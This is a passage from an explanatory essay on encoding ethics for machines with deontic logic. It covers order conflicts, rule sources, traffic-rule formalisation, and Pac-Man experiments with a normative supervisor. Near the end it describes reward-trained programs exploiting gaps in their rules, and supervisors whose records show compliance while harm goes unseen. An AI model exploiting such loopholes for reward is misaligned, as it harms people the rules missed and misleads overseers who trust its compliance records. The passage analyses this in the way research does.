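- If your sister first forbids you to cook vegetables and then tells you to help her cook them, you have to help. You still may not cook peppers by yourself.
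- If she first tells you to help and then forbids you to cook vegetables, the ban cancels the request completely.

Olson and colleagues call the principle that specific rules take priority a "red herring". If you must cook on Monday but must not cook vegetables, the narrower rule prevails whichever came first, but only because the rules don't conflict, since you can cook something else.

This explains some cases, but recency is not always a good substitute for specificity. Suppose your friend tells you on Monday never to give him his car keys when he is drunk, and on Tuesday to give them to him whenever he asks. The calculus implies that you should now give him the keys even when he is drunk, because the second request came later and covers every occasion, but he almost certainly meant Monday's request to stand as an exception.

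Recency is even less suitable for duties to different people. If you see the child in the canal and your friend then phones to insist that you come to the café, the phone call shouldn't take priority just because it came later. Olson and colleagues do not claim that it should; they consider one person's norms at a time and leave combining several people's norms to future work. They prove twelve theorems about pairs of statements but report no experiments, so it is not known how often the calculus handles real requests correctly.

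### Where the rules and facts come from

Most of these results show that a program follows the rules it was given, not that the rules are good. In Neufeld's smaller maze, for example, the moral rule was that Pac-Man ought to be benevolent. Two further rules stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Under these rules, a program that never helps anyone counts as benevolent as long as it doesn't eat the blue ghost.

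Neufeld and colleagues ask whether engineers have the right to decide which ethics a machine should follow, and note that support for ethical principles varies between cultures. Dennis and Perea del Olmo suggest that a program could learn the rankings from the consensus of ethicists, as the earlier system GenEth does, and that the people affected could revise them later. This would work best for conflicts on which ethicists agree. For other conflicts, someone would still have to choose whose view the program adopts, and a ranking doesn't show how close the decision was.

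Even if everyone agrees on the rules, the machine needs to recognize when they apply. Neufeld gives the example of a traffic law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. One could write this as

1. red ⇒ O(¬proceed)
2. red, O(¬proceed) ⇒ O(¬turn right)
3. red, safe ⤳ turn right

Rule 2 is needed to state that turning right counts as proceeding, which a human driver would take for granted. The defeater in rule 3 then lifts the ban on turning right. The hard part is defining "safe". Neufeld suggests a rule that moving within a metre of another object is unsafe, as one condition among possibly many. If it were the only one, the car could follow the rules correctly and still turn while a pedestrian two metres away was stepping off the kerb, and it might hit her.

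In Pac-Man, the supervisor receives the exact position of every ghost. A hospital computer would have to determine that opening a file violates a patient's privacy, and a rescue robot would have to distinguish a drowning child from one who is playing. A neural network could supply such facts, but its classifications would be as hard to explain as the maxims that Sanwoolu proposes having a neural network write for Kant's test.

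The learning program also has to be able to detect the distinctions that the rules make. In one of Neufeld's tests, a new rule permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The program continued to avoid both, because it could detect how many ghosts were near but not their colour. After Neufeld enabled it to detect colour, it ate about 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games.

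Finally, some situations fall under no rule. The supervisor allows any move it cannot show to be forbidden, so situations nobody foresaw are left to a program that has learned to maximize its reward. Gaps in the rules are more dangerous here than they would be with most people, because a person who finds a loophole may have no interest in using it, while a program trained by reward will tend to use it whenever doing so increases its reward. Under the opposite policy, which forbade any move that might lead to trouble, Pac-Man never won a game.

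The supervisor's reports help with conflicts between rules and with situations where every move breaks a rule. They are less useful for finding missing rules. The game counts the ghosts Pac-Man eats independently of the supervisor, so researchers can spot violations the supervisor missed. Outside a game, there may be no such count. If a robot had no rule about rescuing drowning children, it would walk past a child drowning in a canal, and its records would show that it had followed all its rules.
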